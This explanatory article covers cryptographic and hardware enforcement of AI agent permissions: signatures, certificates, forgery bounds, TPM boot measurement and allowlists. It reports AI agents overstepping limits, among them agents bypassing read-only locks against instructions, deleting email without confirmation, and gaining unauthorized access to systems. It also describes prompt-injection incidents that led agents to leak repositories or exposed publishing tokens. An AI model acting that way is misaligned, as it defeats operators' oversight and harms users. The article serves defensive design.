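# Enforcing AI permissions with cryptography and secure hardware

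## Why AI permissions are being moved from instructions to keys

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as files, web services and payment systems. The people who deploy an agent usually want to limit what it does. They can write the limits into its instructions and rely on the model to follow them, or they can set up the surrounding systems so that forbidden actions require a key, a secret value that the agent does not have. Withholding the key is the core of cryptographic enforcement. The technology is decades old, and web browsers, bank cards and phones depend on it, but applying it to AI agents is recent.

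A company might use a coding agent to prepare new versions of a program. The agent is allowed to fix bugs, run the tests, raise the version number and build the package, which is the file customers will download, on its own. It needs a release manager's approval to publish the package, meaning to send it to the registry from which customers' computers fetch updates. The company requires approval at this step because, while a mistake in a draft wastes an afternoon, a bad release reaches every computer that updates before someone withdraws it.

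### A limit written as a sentence

The easiest way to set the limit is to add a line such as "Prepare the release, but do not publish it without approval" to a context file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent loads when it starts work. The model reads the line as text, alongside the source code, bug reports and everything else the agent reads. The line makes publishing less likely but does not remove the agent's ability to publish. If the agent's environment holds the token that the registry requires, the agent can publish at any moment, and only the model's choice of next action prevents it.

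Agents follow such instructions unevenly. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 6,541 commits (saved changes to code) that agents had made in 268 public repositories. It could check 2,053 written instructions against these commits, and mean compliance was 59.8 percent. Agents followed some instructions every time and others never, so the average does not mean that an agent has a 40 percent chance of publishing against orders. Agents may well always obey a blunt prohibition, but the company has no good way of knowing this beforehand.

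*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents for overstepping in general. On system tasks, agents disturbed their environment in up to 53 percent of cases, for instance by installing software nobody had asked for. On file-management tasks, they changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of cases. They still appeared to finish their tasks, so checking only the end result would have missed the overstepping.

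Two cases come closer to the release example. In both, a person had told the agent to stop before a final step, and it went ahead with no attacker involved. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her email in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a small Claude model that was told to stop before the final submission of a web form but submitted several times, expecting one more confirmation page.

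### A limit held in a key

If the registry instead accepts only packages that the release manager has digitally signed, the agent can still write the publish command, whether on its own or because someone tricked it, but the registry will reject any package without a valid signature. Enforcement no longer depends on whether the model follows the rule, because a different program on a different computer checks the signature.

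The agent cannot make up a signature because of how hash functions and key pairs work. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

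A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone. To sign a file, the owner computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key can check that they match. The verifier is the component that performs this check and refuses to act if it fails. In the release example, the verifier is the registry.

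A toy version that can be worked by hand uses RSA, a signature method from the 1970s. The release manager's public key is the pair of numbers 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The file to sign is the word "ship". The hash function adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet (19 + 8 + 9 + 16 = 52) and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 19. To sign, the manager raises 19 to the 7th power and again takes the remainder after division by 33. That remainder, 13, is the signature.

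The registry can check the signature without knowing the 7. It receives the word "ship" and the signature, 13. It hashes the word and gets 19. Then it raises the signature to the 3rd power, which gives 2,197, and divides by 33. The remainder is 19, which matches the hash, so the registry accepts the word. If somebody changes the word to "skip" on the way, its hash becomes 22 while the signature still gives 19, so the registry rejects it.

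This toy example is easy to break. "Hips" has the same letters as "ship" and therefore the same toy hash, so the signature 13 fits it too. Real signatures therefore need a hash function for which nobody can find two files with the same hash. Anyone can also see that 33 is 3 times 11 and quickly calculate the private key from those factors. Modern RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits. No publicly known method can factor such a number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist.

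A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the package. The registry must still find out whose key it is, so it uses a certificate, which is a short statement, such as "this public key belongs to the company's release manager until next June", signed by another party with its own private key. The registry checks the certificate the same way it checks the package. The other party's key must also be verified, perhaps through a further certificate, and this chain ends at the root of trust, the hardware, code or key that the system relies on but that nothing else in the system checks. A browser comes with a list of root keys, and a phone maker can fix one permanently in a chip. If an attacker replaces the root key or steals its private half, every check that depends on it can still pass, but passing no longer shows who signed the package.

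Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, whereas a signed file stays readable to everybody. To enforce permissions, a verifier can require a signature before it acts, and a system can keep a file, an AI model or another key encrypted until some condition is met.

### Secrets that work for whoever holds them

Agents mostly log in with bearer secrets, such as access tokens and API keys (long strings that a service issues to a program in place of a password). A bearer secret works for whoever holds it, usually from any computer. It has to be sent to the service, and before that it typically sits in a file or in memory where the agent can read it and repeat it. Someone who signs instead keeps the private key and sends only signatures, each valid for a single message.

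This arrangement is worse for agents than for human developers, according to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes giving agents keys that stay inside secure hardware. Agents start other programs that their own safeguards do not monitor, and they act at machine speed with nobody checking each step. They also read a lot of text from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the AI treats as an instruction. The owner's orders and a stranger's bug report both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell them apart.

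Ganesan lists a 2025 incident in which a malicious issue (a bug report or request that anyone can file) in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and post their contents in public. A single token covered every repository the user could reach. In the Nx "s1ngularity" attack of the same year, malicious package versions collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI tools already on those machines to help search. The Shai-Hulud worm stole publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into packages its victims maintained, which worked because the tokens were long-lived and valid from any machine. GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked credentials, analysed data from the worm's second wave and found 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 compromised machines. Automated build servers, the kind of machine a release agent would run on, made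 up 59 percent of those machines.

Ganesan's table omits the closest real case to the release example. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes how an outsider published a version of Cline, an AI coding agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI model to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could file an issue and the model could run commands, so an attacker could plant text in an issue to make the model run their code. The sorting job had no permission to publish, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which gave an attacker a path to the publishing tokens. A security researcher reported the hole on 1 January 2026 and, after getting no response, made it public on 9 February. The developers removed the sorting job within half an hour and began replacing the tokens, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry that distributes JavaScript packages.

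On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. It stayed current for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw without users' consent, on thousands of systems according to Krebs on Security. It did little other damage. Cline's developers confirmed that the main program file was unchanged by comparing its SHA-256 hash with that of the previous version. The npm registry had worked as designed, since it required only a valid token to publish.

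Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each new version carries a signed statement identifying the source code and build run that produced it. If Cline had stopped using them earlier, the outsider would have had no token to reuse. An attacker who took over the release job might still make it publish for them, an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

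Ganesan blames the incidents on more than readable secrets. Credentials allowed far more than the task required, services could not tell an agent's actions from its owner's, and safeguards ran inside the process they were supposed to constrain, so text that subverted the agent could subvert the safeguards too. A vault that hides the token from the model helps with readable secrets but leaves most of the other problems in place.

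How common bearer secrets are depends on what one counts. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer outside tools to AI models through a shared standard. According to Ganesan, 88 percent of the servers need credentials, 53 percent rely on static keys or tokens, and 8.5 percent use OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access, typically through short-lived tokens. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) is the source of these figures, and its publisher, Astrix, sells credential security. Skverer's team collected the README files, or introductory pages, of 5,205 repositories and used a language model to classify them. About 30 percent of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages are based on fewer servers than Ganesan's wording suggests. Skverer also cautions that the model probably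 got the 88 percent figure wrong, and the model could not identify the credential type for 26.4 percent of servers.

Later studies tested running servers instead of reading their documentation. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 40.55 percent of nearly 8,000 servers required no credential, 29 percent took a static token or key, and 30.45 percent used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found no OAuth on 91.8 percent of them. Both studies looked at what a server requires from its callers, while Skverer mainly looked at which credentials a server uses to reach other services, so the results do not show a trend from Skverer's numbers, but OAuth is in the minority in all three.

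OAuth would not settle the matter. As Ganesan notes, its tokens are bearer tokens by default, though they expire sooner and permit less. Many services also do not support OAuth, so many MCP tools ask users for long-term API keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Some of those keys end up in public. GitGuardian, the source of Ganesan's leak figures, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34 percent in a year. MCP configuration files accounted for 24,008 unique secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to paste keys into those files. More than 64 percent of the leaked credentials that the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

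### Who might get around the limit

Three adversaries matter for AI permissions, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another.

A misled agent acts on text that an outsider has planted. In the release example, an outsider might write in a bug report that the manager has already approved the release, and the agent then runs the publish command. Withholding the key works well here because the outsider can't make the agent do anything it couldn't already do, though they can still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do.

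An agent may seek a forbidden result without an outsider's influence or any hidden aim. It may try to bypass the approval step simply because customers want the fix and publishing delivers it. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems while pursuing only the cybersecurity exercises they had been set. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases on real websites. In most of them, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the company's account, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Guarding the publish command is not enough to stop such an agent, because it may search for a copy of the key, a second registry with laxer checks, or a person who will approve without reading.

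The remaining adversary is a person who controls the machine, such as an administrator, a thief with the laptop, or the operator of the data centre. This person can read the disk, replace the program that checks signatures and, with enough equipment, probe the chips. Ganesan's threat model excludes administrators of developers' machines and physical attacks on secure hardware. A company protecting its own releases can often accept this, since the administrator is its own employee. The omission matters much more when the key exists to restrain the machine's owner, as with an AI chip that must not run without a licence.

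## What it means for an action to be cryptographically unavailable

The company can tell the release agent not to publish, put a program between the agent and the registry that refuses the request, or withhold the manager's signature. Publishing is cryptographically unavailable to the agent only when the registry requires a value that the agent does not have and cannot compute, such as that signature.

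### Forbidden, refused or unavailable

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls written prohibitions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism exists. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agents with stored memories, found that agents took an unsafe action in 12.9 percent of the trials in which their prompt explicitly prohibited it. Most of the violations came from the scenario about deleting backups, and the rate across the other four scenarios was 4.6 percent. Agents never deleted logs and almost never waived a login check, which the study attributes to the models' training rather than the written rule.

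A checking program, instead of the model, decides whether an action is allowed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of an outside client who asks a company's agent about an unreleased product. A rule in Datalog, a logic programming language, blocks the reply unless the system has recorded a vice-president's approval connected to that request. Rewording the reply does not help, because the rule does not depend on the wording. Security engineers call such a checker a reference monitor. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), it has to check every relevant access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse.

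*On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (2016) points out that a trusted reference monitor still has to validate cryptographic credentials. But requiring a signature makes false approvals much harder to create. In the Datalog example, anyone who can write to the approval record can open the gate. A registry that checks signatures stores only the manager's public key, so a thief who copies everything on it still cannot approve a package. The agent can even deliver the signed package, because any change to it would invalidate the signature.

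### To whom, by which route and for how long

An action is cryptographically unavailable to an actor when its effect requires a value that depends on a secret, and the actor does not have that value and cannot feasibly compute it. This depends on the actor, the effect, the route used to produce the effect and the time period considered.

The manager can publish, but publishing is unavailable to the release agent unless the manager leaves the private key in a file the agent can read. Availability also depends on which effect is being considered. The signature requirement stops the agent from getting a new package accepted by the registry, but the agent could still post a download link in a public bug report, and some customers would install the package by hand.

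It is easy to overlook some of the routes to an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares places to put a check. A guard next to the model can block a proposed call, but a helper agent can bypass the guard by calling the email tool directly. Only a check at the service itself is sure to refuse that call. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) closes the other routes in a cloud system by making every interface that can change the system accept only the credentials of one broker, a separate program that carries out approved actions.

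The period matters because keys leak, certificates expire and mathematicians find better attacks. The company can therefore claim, for example, that until the manager's certificate expires in June, the agent cannot get a new package accepted through the registry's upload interface without the manager's signature.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers make "cannot compute" precise with a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the private key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, set out the definition that became standard, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). The game runs as follows:

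1. The challenger generates a private key sk and a public key pk, and gives pk to the attacker. A number λ, the security parameter, sets the length of the keys.
2. The attacker picks a message m₁ and receives its signature, σ₁ = Sign(sk, m₁). It then picks m₂, perhaps in the light of σ₁, and continues up to some m_q.
3. The attacker outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*. It wins if Verify(pk, m\*, σ\*) = 1 and m\* is not one of m₁, …, m_q.

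A signature scheme is unforgeable if every attacker A whose running time grows at most polynomially in λ has

Pr[A wins] ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for a function that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. "Existential" means that the attacker wins with any new message at all, including gibberish.

The assumption that an attacker can choose what the key holder signs fits a release agent well, because the agent builds the packages, the manager signs them, and the agent can read the signatures afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the key holder to a notary who must sign more or less any document on demand.

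An attacker can win this game against the toy RSA key from the previous section (public key 3 and 33, private key 7) if the manager signs numbers directly, without hashing them. One way is to choose a signature first and then compute the message it fits. The cube of 2 is 8, so 2 is a valid signature on the message 8. An attacker who wants a signature on 6 can instead ask the manager to sign 2 and 3, which gives 29 and 9. Their product is 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33. This makes 30 a valid signature on 6, because 30³ is 27,000, which leaves a remainder of 6. A good hash function blocks both methods, since the attacker would need to find files whose hashes have the right values.

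NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, which the US standards agency uses to evaluate new quantum-resistant schemes, specifies that signatures should have existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). The criteria assume an attacker who has seen signatures on up to 2⁶⁴ messages of the attacker's choice. A manager who signed one package a second would need about 585 billion years to produce that many.

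The definition of forgery does not cover two attacks that could hurt the company. The agent could persuade the manager to sign a bad package, but the signature would be genuine, and Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. The agent could also replay an old message with its old signature, such as last year's release, which contains a security hole that the company has since fixed. The lecture notes *Digital Signatures* leave replay prevention to counters or timestamps, which the verifier has to check in addition to the signature.

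### Adding up the ways around

If a package gets published without proper authorization, at least one of four things has happened. Someone forged a signature (F). Someone reached the effect by another route, which includes finding a copy of the private key (R). The verifier was faulty or an attacker had tampered with it (V). Or the key holder approved the wrong thing (H). The chance of an unauthorized effect is therefore at most the sum of the four chances:

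P(unauthorized effect) ≤ P(F) + P(R) + P(V) + P(H)

The inequality holds whether or not the four events are independent. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, derive a similar bound with two terms. In their system, an agent proves to a gateway that its request satisfies a policy, without revealing the private details. Their bound on replay adds the chance of breaking the proof system to the chance that the gateway fails to track which proofs it has accepted. They also warn that if someone encodes the policy wrongly, a valid proof can authorize the wrong request. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, caution that one programming error can make the most secure cryptographic system completely insecure.

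Suppose that the chance of forgery is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, and that the manager mistakenly signs a bad package once in 1,000 releases. If the other two chances are zero, the bound is almost exactly 0.001, because mistaken approval is about 3.4 × 10³⁵ times more likely than forgery. A better review procedure that halved the manager's mistakes would halve the risk, while a longer key would make no measurable difference. If other routes and verifier faults each add a chance of 1 in 10,000, the total rises to 0.0012, and the chance of forgery is still negligible.

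Small chances also add up over many releases. If each release has a 0.1 percent chance of being approved by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 releases is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. The error rate can be treated as fixed only if nobody is steering the requests. An agent determined to get its fix out can choose how to describe the package and ask again after a refusal.

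### Requiring several approvals

Requiring more than one signature can reduce mistaken approvals. Under M-of-N approval, the verifier acts only when at least M of N authorized people have signed. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for signing the safety rules in its design, which places a rule checker between an AI and the machine it controls.

With a 3-of-5 rule, the registry stores five people's public keys and accepts a package once any three of the keys have signed the same hash. A thief with two of the keys cannot publish, and two approvers can be on holiday without delaying a release. If the company loses three keys, it cannot publish anything until someone replaces them at the registry.

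If each of the five mistakenly signs a bad package with a chance of 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.001³ × 0.999² + 5 × 0.001⁴ × 0.999 + 0.001⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁸,

or 1 in 100 million. Independence does most of the work here, and it is doubtful when all five people read the same summary, written by the agent. If one release in 10,000 comes with a summary good enough to fool everybody, the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure.

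### Withholding permission and withholding information

Publishing a package is a verification-gated action. The registry could accept any package, and the signature matters only because the registry refuses packages without one, so an attacker who takes over the registry can publish without a signature.

A decryption-gated action fails because the actor lacks information. Suppose the company keeps an encrypted copy of its customer database on the build server. The agent may have full rights on that machine and be able to copy the file anywhere, but it cannot read the records without the key, even if no program refuses it access. *Cryptographic Enforcement of Information Flow Policies without Public Information* (2014) gives the usual reasons for this approach: software access control fails when an attacker compromises the machine it runs on, and it does not work when an untrusted third party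 stores the data.

The hard part is then getting the right keys to the right people. Decryption also cannot be undone. A registry can start rejecting a revoked key within seconds, but someone who has already read the customer database may still have a copy.

Some systems combine the two. The company could encrypt the registry's access token and give the agent the decryption key only after the manager approves. The token is then decryption-gated, but the program that decides when to release the key is a verifier, and it can be faulty. Publishing itself cannot be purely decryption-gated, because it is something the registry does, not information the agent lacks.

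### Trying every key

Wang and colleagues illustrate how small the forgery term can be by estimating how long it would take to guess a 256-bit key. They imagine that each of the world's 8 billion people contributes a processor with 128 cores running at 3 billion cycles a second, and that each core tests one key per cycle. Together the processors test about 3 × 10²¹ keys a second. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷, and on average the search succeeds halfway through:

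(½ × 2²⁵⁶) ÷ (3.07 × 10²¹ per second) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁵⁵ seconds

That is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a key that an attacker can find only by guessing, as is believed of good encryption with a single shared key. The signature methods that Wang and colleagues name have mathematical structure that attackers can exploit. Against Ed25519 and the usual 256-bit form of ECDSA, which both use elliptic curves, the best publicly known methods for ordinary computers need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. RSA with 3,072-bit keys offers comparable strength, because factoring the public number is far quicker than trying every private key. At the same imaginary rate, 2¹²⁸ steps take about 3.5 billion years, which is shorter by a factor of more than 10³⁸ but still too long for such an attack to threaten the company. This estimate does not account for quantum computers.

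### Infinite intelligence and finite computation

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that such guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, because even an infinitely intelligent AI could break the cryptography only by exhaustive key search. They define infinite intelligence as complete knowledge of the system, including its source code, which lets the AI find every vulnerability and compute the best strategy. The claim is sound if the AI merely knows the design, since the algorithms are already public and only the key is secret.

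The guarantee fails if the AI also has unlimited computation. Anyone with the public key can test a guess at the private key by signing a message with the guess and checking the signature against the public key, so an attacker with unlimited time will eventually succeed. This is why the forgery game limits the attacker's running time. Some cryptography is secure even against unlimited computation. A one-time pad masks a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An attacker who tries every key gets every possible message of that length and can't tell which is real. Public-key signatures can't offer this protection because anyone with the public key must be able to check them.

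The claim also depends on the underlying problems staying hard, and finding shortcuts takes intelligence. Goldwasser and colleagues list several signature schemes that had been broken by 1988. After Ong, Schnorr and Shamir proposed one, John Pollard found an algorithm that forged a signature on any message without knowing the secret key or searching through possible keys. Pollard then broke a second version, and five other researchers broke a third, also without such a search.

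Nobody has proved that today's schemes are free of such shortcuts. The textbook *Foundations of Cybersecurity* explains that a proof without assumptions is unlikely even for ordinary encryption, because it would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. NIST treats security proofs as useful evidence that can rule out common kinds of attack, but notes that they generally rest on unproven assumptions. *Signatures*, an online textbook chapter, says a deployed scheme should be "conjectured" unforgeable, preferably with a supporting proof.

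Wang and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the assumptions remain valid and the keys stay secret. With that condition, the same claim could be made for any well-designed cryptographic system. Their formal proof treats hash functions as collision-free, meaning that two different files never share a hash. This cannot be literally true, because there are more possible files than hashes. The realistic assumption is that nobody can find a collision with feasible computation, so the proof still depends on a limit to the AI's computing power. It also assumes that the AI runs on a separate device from the machine it controls, that it makes no physical attacks, and that people can write adequate safety rules. These assumptions exclude much of the risk from other routes and mistaken approvals.

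### Actions that need no credential

Much of a coding agent's work is editing local files, which requires no credential. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested what agents do when a source file they want to change is read-only. Without a written policy, they bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 percent of cases, perhaps because they took it for a mistake. The researchers then repeated the same 100 cases with a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 cases. In one, it acknowledged the rule, ran commands to remove the lock, and then tried to get around the lock with the version-control program git.

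The operating system refuses to write to a read-only file, but an account that owns the file can usually lift the restriction without any secret. The company could run the agent under an account without that right, or give it a disposable copy of the project, where edits would matter only once a person approved the result. The agent could still weaken a test in the copy so that a broken package passes, which would make the manager more likely to sign the package by mistake.

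### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through steps that are each allowed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an agent that is diagnosing a failed deployment. It is allowed to select an unreviewed build, record a review, and direct customer traffic to the selected build, but not to expose customers to unreviewed code. If it skips the review, it breaks that rule by directing traffic to the build, the same step it would be allowed to take after a review.

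A checker that has a fixed list of permitted actions and no memory must therefore give the same answer both times. Allowing the last step can let unreviewed code reach customers, but refusing it also blocks legitimate work. Zhu and Wang prove that for some policies no checker of this kind can be safe and also allow every action that is harmless on its own. Requiring a signature for each step helps only if the signer or the verifier takes the earlier steps into account.

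The proposed solution is a checker that holds a task contract approved by a person. The contract lists permitted sequences, forbidden states and outstanding obligations, such as the review. When the agent changes its plan, the checker tests whether everything the new plan could lead to stays within the contract, and it checks again just before each protected effect. In 48 test cases in which the agent's plan had drifted from the task, the system never reached a forbidden state, and it completed all 48 matching harmless cases. A comparison checker that examined only the sequence of actions wrongly allowed 11 cases in which the violation involved something else, such as the resources used or outdated information. The tests took place in a small, fully specified world, and the safety proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the checker and that the checker's model covers all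 the relevant facts.

Real agents work across many services, and Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document is not thereby allowed to send it to someone. They find that history-based checks can enforce rules linking one call to another only when the monitor observes those calls. For example, the release agent is allowed to read the company's private source code to fix bugs, and to comment on public bug reports. If it pastes the code into a comment, it publishes the code without the manager's key, and the registry never receives a request it could refuse.

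## How signatures decide which software a machine will run

An attacker who takes over the registry can replace the program that checks signatures with one that accepts everything. Machines can guard against this by checking signatures on their own software before running it. Each program has to be checked by the one that ran before it, because a tampered program could report that it is fine. The first program has no earlier one to check it, so it has to be one that nobody can change.

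### From power-on to the operating system

The iPhone is a simple case because one company signs everything. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the processor starts with code in the Boot ROM, memory whose contents Apple fixes during chip fabrication. The ROM contains Apple's root public key and uses it to check the signature on iBoot, the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system. iBoot then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode instead of starting up, and its owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

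The Boot ROM is the phone's root of trust. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, the rest of the system cannot detect misbehavior in a root of trust. A bug in the ROM is especially serious because the maker also cannot patch it.

A data-centre chip's manufacturer and owner may both want a say in what it runs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open-source root of trust for chips such as data-centre CPUs and GPUs, lets both sign its firmware, the low-level software that runs first. The chip stores only hashes of their public keys, in fuses, which are tiny links that a manufacturer can burn once and nobody can restore. The firmware comes with the full keys. The ROM hashes those keys, compares the results with the fuses, checks that the manufacturer has not revoked the key in use, and verifies the signatures. The boot fails if the keys do not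 match the fuses. If a signature is wrong, Caliptra signals to the rest of the chip that the firmware needs recovery. In OpenTitan, another open-source design, the *Mask ROM Specification* says that the ROM shuts down when validation fails.

On an ordinary PC or server, the built-in UEFI firmware checks boot programs under a standard called Secure Boot. The firmware accepts certificates and hashes listed in a database called db and rejects those listed in another called dbx, according to the security company ESET. A boot program runs only if it matches an entry in db and none in dbx. Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates in db, so Microsoft largely decides which boot programs can run on PCs, including those that run Linux.

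Suppose the company's build server runs Linux. Getting Microsoft's signature on every new Linux boot loader would be slow, so Microsoft signs a shim, a small program that contains the Linux distributor's own certificate. The firmware checks the shim against Microsoft's certificate. The shim then checks the boot loader, usually GRUB 2, against the distributor's certificate, and GRUB 2 checks the kernel the same way. The distributor can therefore issue new kernels without asking Microsoft to sign them.

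Systems differ more in what they check after the kernel starts. On Macs with Apple's T2 chip, the kernel verifies the signed disk volume that holds the rest of the operating system, and the boot stops if that check fails, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Macs boot securely, or can’t* (2024). A typical Linux kernel under Secure Boot requires signatures for its own add-on modules but starts ordinary programs whether or not they are signed.

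### Refusing software or recording it

Secure boot refuses unsigned code. Measured boot refuses nothing and keeps a record of what ran. Before each program hands over control, it hashes the next one and sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM, a chip that holds a set of registers for the purpose. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which makes the TPM compute

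new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ appends the measurement to the old value. The only other way to change the registers that record the boot is to restart the machine, which resets them.

In a toy version with two-digit numbers, the register starts at 00. Extending it means writing the measurement after the old value, reading the four digits as one number, and taking the remainder after division by 97 as the new value. The measurements are 21 for the boot loader, 40 for the kernel, and 65 for the program that runs the builds.

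| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected software | 0021 → 21 | 2140 → 06 | 0665 → **83** |
| Altered kernel (41 instead of 40) | 0021 → 21 | 2141 → 07 | 0765 → **86** |
| Kernel before boot loader | 0040 → 40 | 4021 → 44 | 4465 → **03** |

The toy hash is weak enough that someone who has booted the altered kernel can still reach 83 by reporting 62 instead of 65 at the last step, because 762 also leaves a remainder of 83. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a value for SHA-256. The altered kernel also cannot keep itself out of the record, because the boot loader measures it before starting it, and any false entries the kernel adds afterwards do not remove the true one.

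The register's final value does not show which programs ran, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. Anyone can recompute the register's value from the log. The log needs no protection of its own, because an edited log would no longer produce that value. Caliptra keeps one set of registers for the current firmware and another for everything since power-on. The second set is useful when chips update without restarting. A chip that went from version A to B to C ends up with the same firmware as one that went straight from A to C, but only the first was exposed to any flaws in B.

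A TPM only records each stage of the boot, so the code that starts each stage must do any blocking. Wang and colleagues, whose AI rule checker relies on a boot chain of this kind, describe the TPM as validating each stage, which credits it with that code's job. The TPM's record has an effect only when something depends on it, such as a remote party that demands a signed copy (remote attestation) or a key that the TPM releases only if the record is as expected.

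### Sealing a key to a register value

To seal a key, software gives the TPM the key and the register values required to unlock it. The TPM returns an encrypted copy of the key, which it will decrypt only when its registers match those values. In the toy example, the company could seal the build server's disk key to the value 83. If someone boots the altered kernel, the register holds 86, so the TPM won't decrypt the key and the disk stays locked.

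GNU GRUB's *TPM2 key protector in GRUB* describes this arrangement for Linux machines. If the TPM's key does not unlock the disk, GRUB prompts for a passphrase. The passphrase also unlocks the disk, so the company has to keep it away from the agent too.

A legitimate update changes a measurement just as an attack does. The manual for the disk-encryption tool of systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux systems, therefore advises against sealing to the registers that record the exact firmware. It recommends registers that record which certificates the machine accepts, because these usually stay the same across updates. A vendor can also sign a statement of the expected register values for each new kernel, and the TPM then releases the key in any state that the vendor has approved. However, an old kernel with a known vulnerability may satisfy the same seal if the same vendor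 signed it.

Sealing protects the disk from a thief or from someone who boots other software. It does little against the release agent, which runs on the approved system after the disk is unlocked and can read any file its account has permission to read.

### Allowlists and the scripts that pass through them

An iPhone extends the signature chain to its applications, since iOS normally runs only apps whose signatures trace back to Apple. On a build server, the company has to set this up itself. It can use an application allowlist, which lists the only programs the operating system may start. If the list identifies programs by hash, someone has to update it for every new version. Listing publishers by their certificates takes less work but allows everything a publisher has signed, including old versions.

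The operating system can also keep checking files after boot. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as programs open or run them and extend the hashes into TPM register 10. Administrators can also set IMA to block files that lack a correct hash or signature.

Allowlists suit a coding agent poorly because of interpreters, programs that read a text file and carry out the instructions in it. Builds need interpreters such as Python and the command shell, so the list will include both. When the release agent writes a Python script and runs it, the operating system checks only that Python is approved, because it treats the script as a file for Python to read. Some interpreters can also check whether a script is approved, but the company cannot require this for the agent's own work, which consists of writing new code and running it. An allowlist makes more sense on machines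 where no new code should appear, such as the registry or the laptop on which the manager signs releases.

IMA and allowlists check a file when the system loads it, so they can also miss attacks on a program that is already running. If an attacker sends an approved program input that triggers a memory bug, the program may follow the attacker's instructions while its file, its hash and the TPM's registers stay the same.

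### Blocking old versions

An old boot program with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, like last year's release in the registry example, so an attacker can reinstall it unless another check blocks it.

A revocation list such as dbx names the bad versions a machine should refuse, but it can run out of space. BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2, became public in 2020. Red Hat engineers quoted by ESET said that revoking the affected boot programs took 3 certificates and 150 hashes, which used up 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC sets aside for the list. Linux developers then introduced Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which gives each boot component a number that rises with every security fix. The shim refuses any component whose number is below the current minimum, so one number can rule out all earlier versions.

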